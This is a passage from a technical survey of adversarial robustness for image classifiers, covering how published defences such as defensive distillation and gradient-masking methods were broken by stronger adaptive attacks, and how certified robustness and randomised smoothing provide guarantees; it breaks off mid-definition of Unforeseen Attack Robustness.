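where *f*ⱼ is the score of class *j*. If the true maximum is positive, the change that reaches it is an adversarial example. If it is negative, no adversarial example exists within the budget. The trainer still minimises the cross-entropy, now on the pictures that this attacker produces. The two players no longer optimise the same quantity in opposite directions, so the game is not zero-sum.

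Their attack, BETA ("best targeted attack"), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest score difference. Huang and colleagues had come close to this in 2015, when they pointed out that the loss was only a surrogate and proposed an attack aimed at misclassification itself. That attack took *K* times as much computation, so they trained with the ordinary loss.

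Maximising the score difference instead of the cross-entropy removes one of the two gaps between PGD and the guarantee. The other remains, because the score difference is just as hard to maximise for a deep network, and BETA can also stop at a local maximum. A failed BETA attack is therefore no more proof of robustness than a failed PGD attack.

In practice, the measured differences between surrogates are small. Mądry and colleagues had already tried PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which also compares class scores. Their wide CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 46.8% after 30 steps with this loss, slightly higher than the 45.8% after 20 steps with the cross-entropy. Robey and colleagues tested their own PGD-trained network and found an accuracy of 43.6% with ten steps of BETA and 45.9% with 40 steps of PGD, so there the new objective lowered the estimate by more than two points with fewer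 steps per search.

They also compared BETA with AutoAttack, a widely used test made up of four fixed attacks, on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks of the time. BETA's estimates of robust accuracy were 0.03 to 0.17 points higher, so it missed a few failures that AutoAttack found, but it ran about five times as fast. One of AutoAttack's attacks, a targeted version of PGD with an automatic step size, matched or slightly beat BETA on every network when both used 30 steps and one start. Attacks that target each wrong class in turn were already in use, so the paper does more to explain why they work than to provide a stronger attack.

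PGD training suffers from robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls as training continues. Robey and colleagues attributed this to the surrogate loss and trained networks against BETA instead of PGD. The table gives their results for ResNet-18 at 8/255, first at the best point in training and then at the end. APGD is PGD with an automatic step size.

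| Training attack | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7 → 83.2% | 45.9 → 39.5% | 43.6 → 40.2% | 44.4 → 42.6% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4 → 85.3% | 45.2 → 45.0% | 44.5 → 44.4% | 44.3 → 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1 → 81.7% | 49.2 → 48.7% | 46.9 → 45.9% | 45.3 → 45.3% |

Training against BETA nearly eliminated the decline, but most of its advantage disappears if one keeps the best checkpoint instead of the last. The lowest accuracy under any of these attacks is 43.6% for ten-step PGD training and 44.3% for ten-step BETA training. The measured decline also depends on the attack, at 6.5 points under 40-step PGD and 1.7 under APGD.

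It is harder to tell whether the surrogate causes robust overfitting. With ten classes, BETA runs nine searches for each one PGD runs, so networks trained against the two attacks differ in the amount of search as well as the objective. Robey and colleagues plotted robust accuracy against training time for both methods with 5, 10 and 20 steps. BETA training took much longer and tended to give more robust networks, most clearly at the end of training.

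## Robustness claims that stronger attacks overturned, 2016 to 2020

Between 2016 and 2020, several groups tested more than twenty published defences with stronger attacks. Most of the defences came from leading conferences. The new attacks lowered the reported robustness of nearly all of them, often to zero.

### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that involves training two networks. A classifier normally turns its class scores *z* into probabilities with a function called softmax. They added a temperature T to it,

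$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and set T high during training, which spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The first network learns from the ordinary labels and then gives probabilities for every training picture, such as 80% for a seven and 20% for a one. A second network of the same size learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. The defender then uses the second network with T set back to 1.

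Defensive distillation seemed to work very well against an attack that alters a few pixels at a time, cutting its success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Papernot and colleagues thought distillation made the model smoother, because it could shrink the gradients attackers use by a factor of 10^30. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

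That same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that the defence had only inflated the class scores. A network trained at T = 100 learns scores about 100 times larger, which offsets the division by T. The absolute values of the scores for a picture added up to an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

With T back at 1, such large scores make the gradient disappear. If the true class leads another by 5 points, the other class gets a probability of roughly e^(−5), or 0.7%. With a lead of 500 points, it gets about 10^(−217). The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^(−45), so the computer stores zero, and the gradient of the loss is also zero. Dividing every score by 100 restores the gradient without changing any predicted label, because the label depends only on which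 score is largest.

Carlini and Wagner did this, made two other small changes to the attack, and raised its success rate against a distilled network on MNIST from 0.45% to 96.4%. The same attack succeeded on only 86% of pictures against an ordinary network. The comparison is a little unfair because they had adjusted the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

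A month later Carlini and Wagner tried their three new attacks, which use the class scores directly, on distilled networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. All three succeeded on every image, with changes about the same size as those needed for ordinary networks, or slightly larger. Dividing the scores by 100 did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner couldn't explain why. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) acknowledged that attackers could now evade the original defence and proposed a variant.

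Researchers call this problem gradient masking: gradient-based attacks fail on a model although adversarial examples exist.

### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine defenses relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially, within each defense's original threat model.

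Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found three ways in which a defence can hide its gradients. Thermometer encoding, for example, shatters them. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value from 0.62 to 0.68 leaves the row unchanged, and the next digit flips at 0.7. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can move a value from 0.68 to 0.71 and flip that digit, but the slope at 0.68 is zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

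Athalye and colleagues got round this with backward pass differentiable approximation, which runs the defence unchanged to compute its prediction and replaces the jumps with a smooth approximation only when computing the gradient. The gradients are slightly wrong, but over many steps they still lead to adversarial examples.

Other defences make the gradient random. One randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it, so a change computed for one random draw may fail on the next. Its developers had attacked a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns and dismissed an attack on a much larger set as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over fresh random draws at each step, a method called expectation over transformation. Accuracy fell to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times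 it classified the altered image.

Gradients can also vanish in a long computation. PixelDefend uses a generative model to make each image more typical of the training data before classifying it. An exact gradient has to pass back through every step of that model's computation. If each of 100 steps halves the gradient, about 10^(−30) of it is left. Athalye and colleagues avoided the problem by again using their backward-pass approximation.

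In all these cases, the search gets little or no useful direction and finds no adversarial example, so the tester counts the image as robust.

| Defence | Data | Reported accuracy | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
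| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| PGD adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |

The attack on the input transformations used the ℓ2 norm, the attack on cascade adversarial training used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.015, and the others used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The table leaves out three defences. Stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network, fell to 0%. A detector based on the distances between inputs fell to 5%, although its developers had not presented it as a defence. Defense-GAN, the one defence that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially, kept 55% on MNIST. They showed that a perfect version of it would have no robustness, because it would leave some adversarial examples unchanged. The real version's imperfections made the attack less reliable.

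The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues held up. The 47% is slightly higher than the 45.8% they reported, so the new attacks found nothing that the original test had missed. Cascade adversarial training also held up, but its developers had claimed very little robustness, and PGD adversarial training keeps more than 70% accuracy at the same budget. A re-test can therefore confirm the original measurement without showing that the model is robust.

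Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective, lowering accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%. The model had trained against an attack that could not handle the encoding properly, so it never learned to resist a better one. The original results contained a warning sign, because adversarial examples transferred from another model lowered accuracy to 67%, while the developers' white-box attack, which had far more information, lowered it only to 80%.

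### Measuring against a stand-in

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, reached similar conclusions at almost the same time, and defined the error in the measurement. Let ρ(θ) be the adversarial loss from the min-max formula, and let ρ̂(θ, *f*) be the average loss on the changes that a particular attack *f* finds. They called the difference the model's obscurity to that attack:

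$$\mathrm{obscurity}(\theta, f) = \rho(\theta) - \hat{\rho}(\theta, f).$$

If the loss counts errors, obscurity is measured robust accuracy minus true robust accuracy. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate that gets more precise with more test images, but obscurity is a bias that only a better attack can reduce, regardless of the number of images.

Obscurity is as hard to compute as robust accuracy, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. Uesato and colleagues used the SPSA attack, which needs no gradients. It compares the loss when a random pattern is added to the original image with the loss when the same pattern is subtracted from it. Because it measures the loss a small distance away in each direction, it can detect a jump that the gradient misses.

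SPSA lowered the accuracy of PixelDefend on CIFAR-10 from 75% to 10%, so the defence's obscurity to the earlier attack was at least 65 points. Athalye and colleagues lowered it from 46% to 9%. The starting figures differ because they came from different tests of the defence. The two strong attacks work in quite different ways, but their final figures were within about a point of each other.

Obscurity can also arise without masked gradients. The high-level guided denoiser, a defence that cleans each picture with a neural network before classifying it, won a 2017 competition against more than 100 attacks designed without knowledge of which defence they would face. Its developers ran a white-box test using adversarial examples made for the classifier without the denoiser. In a replication by Uesato and colleagues, the defence kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet against such examples. But the denoiser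 is differentiable, so ordinary PGD can attack it and the classifier together, and doing so reduced accuracy to 0%.

Uesato and colleagues also tested a network trained with PGD, since the training might have subtly masked its gradients. The network's accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and only 0.2% of the pictures fooled it under SPSA but not under PGD. This is good evidence that PGD missed few successful attacks on this network, because misleading gradients would not have hindered SPSA in the same way.

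### Checks for a failed attack

Some things must be true of any model's robust accuracy, or of any attack that works properly. Carlini and colleagues built much of their 2019 checklist around such facts:

- More steps never help the defender if the attacker keeps the best result so far. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and if doubling the number of steps still lowers accuracy, the search had not finished.
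- A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy must not rise as the budget grows.
- With an unlimited budget, an attacker can replace the picture with one from another class, so accuracy must reach zero.
- A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. If transferred examples, gradient-free attacks or 10,000 random changes find many failures that the gradient-based attack missed, something is wrong with the gradient-based attack.

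Athalye and colleagues had given a similar list of warning signs in 2018. The unlimited-budget check does not carry over directly to language models. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that even unrestricted attacks on these models could need a lot of manual work to succeed.

The checklist also covers how to combine attacks. Suppose one attack fools the model on the first five of ten pictures and another fools it on the other five. A tester who reports only the strongest single attack will report 50% accuracy. But an attacker can use either method on any picture, so robust accuracy is 0%. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask testers to take the worst result for each picture before averaging.

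Carlini and colleagues warned that a completely ineffective defence could probably pass all of these checks, and that some of the strongest defences, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, did not pass them all. They wanted testers to think about why existing attacks might fail on a new defence and to design an attack specifically for it, known as an adaptive attack.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive attacks

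By 2020 most researchers had taken this advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-tested 13 defences from three leading conferences and substantially lowered the measured robustness of every one.

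*The Odds are Odd* tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to the input and measuring how the class scores change. The detector catches both PGD images, which the model tends to classify with unusual confidence, and images from minimum-norm attacks, which are so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes their label. Its developers had tried an adaptive attack that averaged PGD over the noise, but the model still classified the resulting images with unusual confidence, and they reported detecting 71.4% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10.

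Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's objective so that the attacked picture's class scores would match those of an unaltered picture from another class. The detector caught 17% of the resulting pictures. When they also averaged the new objective over the noise, the detector caught none, even though it flags some ordinary pictures by mistake.

Another defence, k-winners-take-all, was designed to break the gradients. It keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the loss jumps whenever a small change to the input alters which outputs are largest. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step of the attack, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%. As with thermometer encoding, adding the defence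 had undone the benefit of adversarial training.

One defence combines several networks using error-correcting codes. Its developers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image flat grey. They took the shape of the curve of accuracy against budget as evidence against gradient masking, but it shows that the attack had failed.

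The cause was an unstable calculation in the code. Removing it and using a better loss brought accuracy below 20%. Tramèr and colleagues then targeted each wrong class separately, ran every search five times, and counted an attack as successful if it fooled the model at any step, not only the last. This brought accuracy below 5%. Someone who had stopped after the first two changes could have published a robust accuracy of nearly 20% for a model whose robust accuracy was under 5%.

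Breaking these defences required no new techniques. Tramèr and colleagues called the problem "methodological rather than technical" because researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. They picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all thirteen failed does not tell us how many defences fail in general. But they did not select them by result, and their sample shows that neither peer review nor an adaptive attack by the developers was enough to make a robustness figure reliable.

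### What counts as effort

These cases broadly support the common lesson that a robustness figure is only as reliable as the effort spent trying to lower it, but that effort is hard to measure. The number of attacks is a poor guide. One of the 13 defences, which trains several networks to disagree, was tested with a long list of attacks, but three of them were almost identical and ran for only ten steps each.

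Computing time can also mislead. Athalye and colleagues argued that a model is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one. An evaluation needs an attack that would have found adversarial examples if they existed. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a test for this, in which the tester plants adversarial examples in the defended model and checks whether the attack finds them. The test could have exposed 11 of 13 weak evaluations in peer-reviewed papers. An attack that passes may still miss adversarial examples that are harder to find than the planted ones.

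Another idea is to study an attack's path as well as its result. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded 20-step PGD attacks on three small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. One network was trained normally and the other two adversarially, with ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The losses of the two adversarially trained networks rose similarly, to averages of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concluded that loss curves are not a reliable way to rank models.

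The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because Durgule recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so similar curves are to be expected. The results for gradient direction are more convincing. Early in the attack, the similarity between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for one network and 0.20 for the other, although the two were about equally robust. The number of steps before the model fails separated the networks best. But the share of images on which the model never fails is itself an estimate of robust accuracy, so this measure was almost bound to track it.

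The best evidence for a robustness figure is that several groups have tried to lower it in different ways and failed, as happened with PGD adversarial training. Comparisons with new defences are therefore unfair, since a defence tested only by its developers may appear to beat an older one just because nobody else has attacked it yet. Re-testing is also slow. Carlini and colleagues noted that rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defences had taken five times as long as testing them. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave this work to language-model agents, and the best agent of early 2025 broke about a fifth of the defences in their original research code.

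## Guaranteed robustness: certified accuracy and certified radius, from 2018

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed, so some researchers try to prove that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer. Such a proof requires an upper bound on the inner maximum of the min-max formulation, whereas an attack gives only a lower bound.

A proof of this kind for one picture is a certificate, and the largest budget it covers is the picture's certified radius. Certified accuracy at ε is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. *LiST* (2026) gives its relation to the other two figures as

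$$\mathrm{CRA}_\varepsilon \le \mathrm{RA}_\varepsilon \le \mathrm{ERA}_\varepsilon,$$

where CRA is certified accuracy, RA is the true robust accuracy and ERA is the accuracy measured under attack. The true value can lie anywhere between the two outer figures.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, tested two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first, which they had trained adversarially, kept 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their verification program couldn't certify any of the first ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each, so they put the network's certified accuracy at about zero. Its true robust accuracy could therefore be almost anywhere from 0 to 42.0%. The second network, which they had trained to be easy to certify, kept only 36.7% under AutoAttack, but its certified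 accuracy was 35.8%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

### CLEVER, an estimate from gradients

One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the class scores can change. Suppose the score of the predicted class leads another by 3, and this lead can't shrink by more than 6 per unit of distance. An attacker then has to move the picture by at least 0.5 to close it. In general, if the model predicts class *c*, no change smaller than

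$$\beta = \min_{j\neq c} \frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{L_j}$$

can alter the label. Here *L*ⱼ is a Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the lead over class *j* can change. In a region around the picture, it equals the largest gradient of the lead anywhere in that region.

For a large network, nobody can find that largest gradient exactly. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a score, CLEVER, that estimates it from gradients at random points near the picture, using extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. CLEVER needs no attack and works on large ImageNet networks.

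Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that gradient masking can make CLEVER fail just as it makes attacks fail. One example is a fragile network that first rounds every pixel value up to the nearest of 255 levels. The rounding hardly affects the network's answers but, as with thermometer encoding, the gradient is zero between the jumps, so CLEVER rates the network as perfectly robust. The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, but replacing the jumps with steep ramps has the same effect if the ramps are narrow enough for CLEVER's random sample points to miss them. Goodfellow summarized the problem as "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and CLEVER's output does not show when the estimate has failed.

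Later that year, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) combined the score with the backward-pass approximation that Athalye and colleagues had used against thermometer encoding. This deals with the rounding example, but the result is still an estimate, and the tester has to know which part of the model hides the gradient, as with an adaptive attack.

### Bounds that cover every allowed change

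A bound must hold at every point in the allowed set. Interval bound propagation starts with the lowest and highest value each pixel may take, then works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit in the network could reach. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the picture is certified.

The method is fast, but its ranges are often too wide. Suppose a picture has two values, *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 0.3, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.1. One unit computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, which ranges from 0 to 0.4, and another computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, which ranges from 0.6 to 1.0. The correct class leads by the sum of the two units minus 0.7. Adding the lowest values gives a worst lead of −0.1, so the method can't certify the picture. But the sum equals 2*x*₁, which is never below 0.8, so the true worst lead is +0.1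 and the picture is safe. The interval calculation is too pessimistic because it uses *x*₂ = 0.4 in the first unit and *x*₂ = 0.2 in the second, though *x*₂ can't have both values at once.

Exact verification would settle such cases, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, so its running time can grow very quickly with network size. Modern verifiers combine quick bounds with a search that splits the problem into smaller cases. Developers also add the interval bound to the training loss so that networks learn to have tight bounds. Oddly, training with more precise bounds has tended to give worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes this to the loss being harder to optimise.

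Another approach builds the limit into the network by using only layers that can't increase the distance between two inputs. The whole network can't increase it either, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Dividing the top class's lead over the runner-up score by √2 gives a certified ℓ2 radius, which takes a single run of the network to compute. Such networks were small for years, but Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them up to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*.

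### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's internals. Earlier work had used it to certify ImageNet classifiers, but with looser guarantees. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest guarantee that Gaussian noise allows.

Take any base classifier *f*, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in a picture, and see what label *f* gives. The smoothed classifier *g* returns the label that *f* gives most often over all possible noise. Let *p* be the probability of that label. If *p* is above one half, no change to the picture with an ℓ2 size below

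$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer of *g*. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations: a normally distributed number has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64.

The proof considers the worst base classifier that would give the same *p*. An attacker who adds δ to the picture moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily when δ is small compared with σ. The attacker gains most if *f* has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. In that case the probability of the original label falls to

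$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a change of size 0.3 can lower the probability from 0.90 to about 0.75 at worst, and a change of size 0.64 can lower it to one half. Since a classifier with this flat boundary fails just beyond *R*, no one can prove a larger radius from *p* alone.

For a neural network *p* has no formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it:

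1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the picture and guess that the most common label is the winner.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that label.
3. Compute a lower limit for *p* that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

The number of copies affects the certificate even if the model stays the same. With σ = 0.5 and 90 votes out of 100 in the second round, the lower limit for *p* is about 0.775 and the radius 0.38. With 90,000 votes out of 100,000, the limit is 0.897 and the radius 0.63. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 here.

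The base classifier has to recognise very noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained it on noisy pictures. More noise allows larger radii but destroys detail. On ImageNet, they certified 49% of pictures at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. They chose the best noise level for each budget, so the figures come from three models, with clean accuracies of 67%, 57% and 44%.

Later work removes the noise before classifying. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) put an existing diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier. This gave 71% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 without any further training. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) then trained the classifier on the denoiser's worst errors and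 reached 74%.

No single noise level σ works well at both small and large radii, so *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to pick σ for each picture. Its choice is certified to stay the same for every nearby picture. The final radius is the smaller of the two models' certified radii. The second model adds about 60% to the computation. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.75, the method raised certified accuracy by a fifth over earlier methods that adapt the noise.

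### Certified figures in 2025 and 2026

These are among the highest certified accuracies in the recent papers, with the norm and budget for each.

| Data | Norm and budget | Method | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | Training with interval bounds | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Training with interval bounds | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
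| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | Lipschitz network | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing with a denoiser | 79% | 74% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing with a denoiser | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Lipschitz network | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3.0 | Smoothing with a denoiser | 68% | 29% |

The ℓ∞ figures come from Melis and colleagues, who list their results beside those of SortNet, an earlier network with a built-in Lipschitz limit. The Lipschitz results come from Hu and colleagues, and the smoothing results come from Hedayatnia and colleagues.

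At a perturbation size of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy is about 40%, while the best accuracy under attack is more than 70%. These figures come from different networks, so the gap of roughly 30 points doesn't measure the uncertainty about any one model's robustness.

On ImageNet at a budget of 1.0, smoothing certifies nearly three times as many pictures as the Lipschitz network, but its guarantee is only probabilistic. Hedayatnia and colleagues also tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so sampling error alone makes a score of 74% consistent with a true value anywhere from about 65% to 82%. The three-point lead over the 2022 result therefore isn't strong evidence of progress.

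### The average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarise a model by its average certified radius, counting the radius as zero for every picture the model gets wrong. This average is the area under the curve of certified accuracy, just as the average smallest change is the area under the robustness curve. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argued that researchers should stop using this metric.

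Suppose two models are tested on ten pictures with σ = 0.5. The first is right on all ten with *p* = 0.8, so every radius is 0.42 and so is the average. The second is right on only four, but with *p* = 0.999. Those four have a radius of 1.55 and the other six count as zero, so the average is 0.62. The second model has the higher average even though it gets six pictures wrong with no attacker. At a budget of 0.25 the certified accuracies are 100% and 40%, and at 1.0 they are 0% and 40%. The second model is better against large changes but worse against small ones, which the average doesn't show.

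This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises very steeply as *p* approaches 1. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy picture adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one.

Sun and colleagues also proved that a classifier that gives every picture the same label can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius, given enough noisy copies. Its votes always agree, so only the number of copies limits its radius. They compared it with a classifier that has *p* = 0.9 on every picture, using two equally common classes and σ = 1. The constant classifier's average is 0.565 against the other's 0.544 with 50 copies, 0.750 against 0.756 with 100, and 0.913 against 0.909 with 200.

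The bias also appears in real models. Training methods that raised the average on CIFAR-10 lowered *p* on hard pictures, compared with simple training on noisy images. Sun and colleagues got the highest average yet on CIFAR-10 by discarding hard pictures during training and concentrating on easy ones. They also surveyed papers from leading conferences and found ten that customised their models and claimed the best results. Seven improved the average but not certified accuracy at every radius.

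They recommend reporting how *p* is distributed over the test images. For a given σ, this distribution determines certified accuracy at every radius. It also avoids a problem with the average radius, where a few very large values can make up for many failures. Hedayatnia and colleagues still reported the average in 2025, but they also gave certified accuracy at several radii.

### What certificates leave open

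Most certified budgets are small. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing each by 8/255 makes an ℓ2 change of about 12.2. Even a certified radius of 3.0 is only about a quarter of that. The certificates here also cover only changes measured in one norm, so a slight rotation can move a picture far outside the certified radius.

A certificate guarantees that a model's answer is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a model can be confidently wrong about a picture and still have a certificate for the wrong label. Certified accuracy doesn't count such pictures as successes because the test set has labels, but a user with a new picture has no label to check the answer against.

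Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 pictures this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. This helps explain why researchers test so few pictures. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) proposes certificates that need less computation but give a weaker guarantee. Prediction alone takes about 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but it gives no radius.

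Each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so about 50 in 50,000 could be false. Hu and colleagues argue that this rules out smoothing where security is critical, and that higher confidence would require many more noisy copies. But Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy on ImageNet changed little when they varied the confidence level, so the computation needed for certification seems the more serious obstacle.

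A proof of robustness can fail on a real computer, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers round. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found false certificates from a program that had been formally proved correct. Someone who controls a network's weights can make the program falsely certify ordinary test images at standard budgets. Murray's remedy is to calculate separately how far rounding can shift the network's scores and allow for that in the certificate.

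## Scoring models on attacks they were not trained for, from 2019

Nearly all the figures so far, measured or certified, describe a model's robustness to one kind of change. Robustness to one kind often does not carry over to another, and in 2019 several groups began to measure how much carries over.

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was trained only on ℓ∞ changes, but in their PGD tests it also held up fairly well against large ℓ2 changes. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a network of the same design in the same way and also tested it with attacks that need no gradients. Its accuracy fell to 11.3% at an ℓ2 budget of only 2. An ℓ2 attacker can push a few pixels far past the network's brightness thresholds, but PGD misses these changes because it has no gradient to follow.

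### Why one kind of robustness can cost another

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that robustness to one attack can rule out robustness to another, at least for a simple artificial dataset. Each input has a label of +1 or −1, a strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features that are mostly noise but correlate slightly with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of 200 times the label and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

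An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can move the sum of the weak ones by only 2. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.04 hardly affects the strong feature but can shift all the weak ones at once, moving their sum by 400, so that the sum has the right sign only 2.3% of the time. A classifier that relies on the strong feature fails against the ℓ1 attacker, and one that relies on the weak features fails against the ℓ∞ attacker. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is no better than giving every input the same label. Real images are far more complicated, so the proof shows only that such a conflict is possible.

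Conflicts were milder in experiments on photographs. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against five types of attack, then tested each network with 32 attacks of various types and sizes. The five types were ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes, an elastic attack, which warps the picture smoothly, and a JPEG attack, which alters the picture's compressed form.

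Training against large elastic warps made networks more accurate on such warps but less accurate under every other type of attack. Compared with ℓ∞ training, training against ℓ2 changes gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all the others.

### Unforeseen Attack Robustness

These comparisons need a common scale, since we can't tell from the definitions whether an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 is a stronger attack than a given warp or a layer of fog. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) scores models against an attack relative to the performance of a network adversarially trained on that attack.

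For an attack *A* and a model *M*, the Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) is

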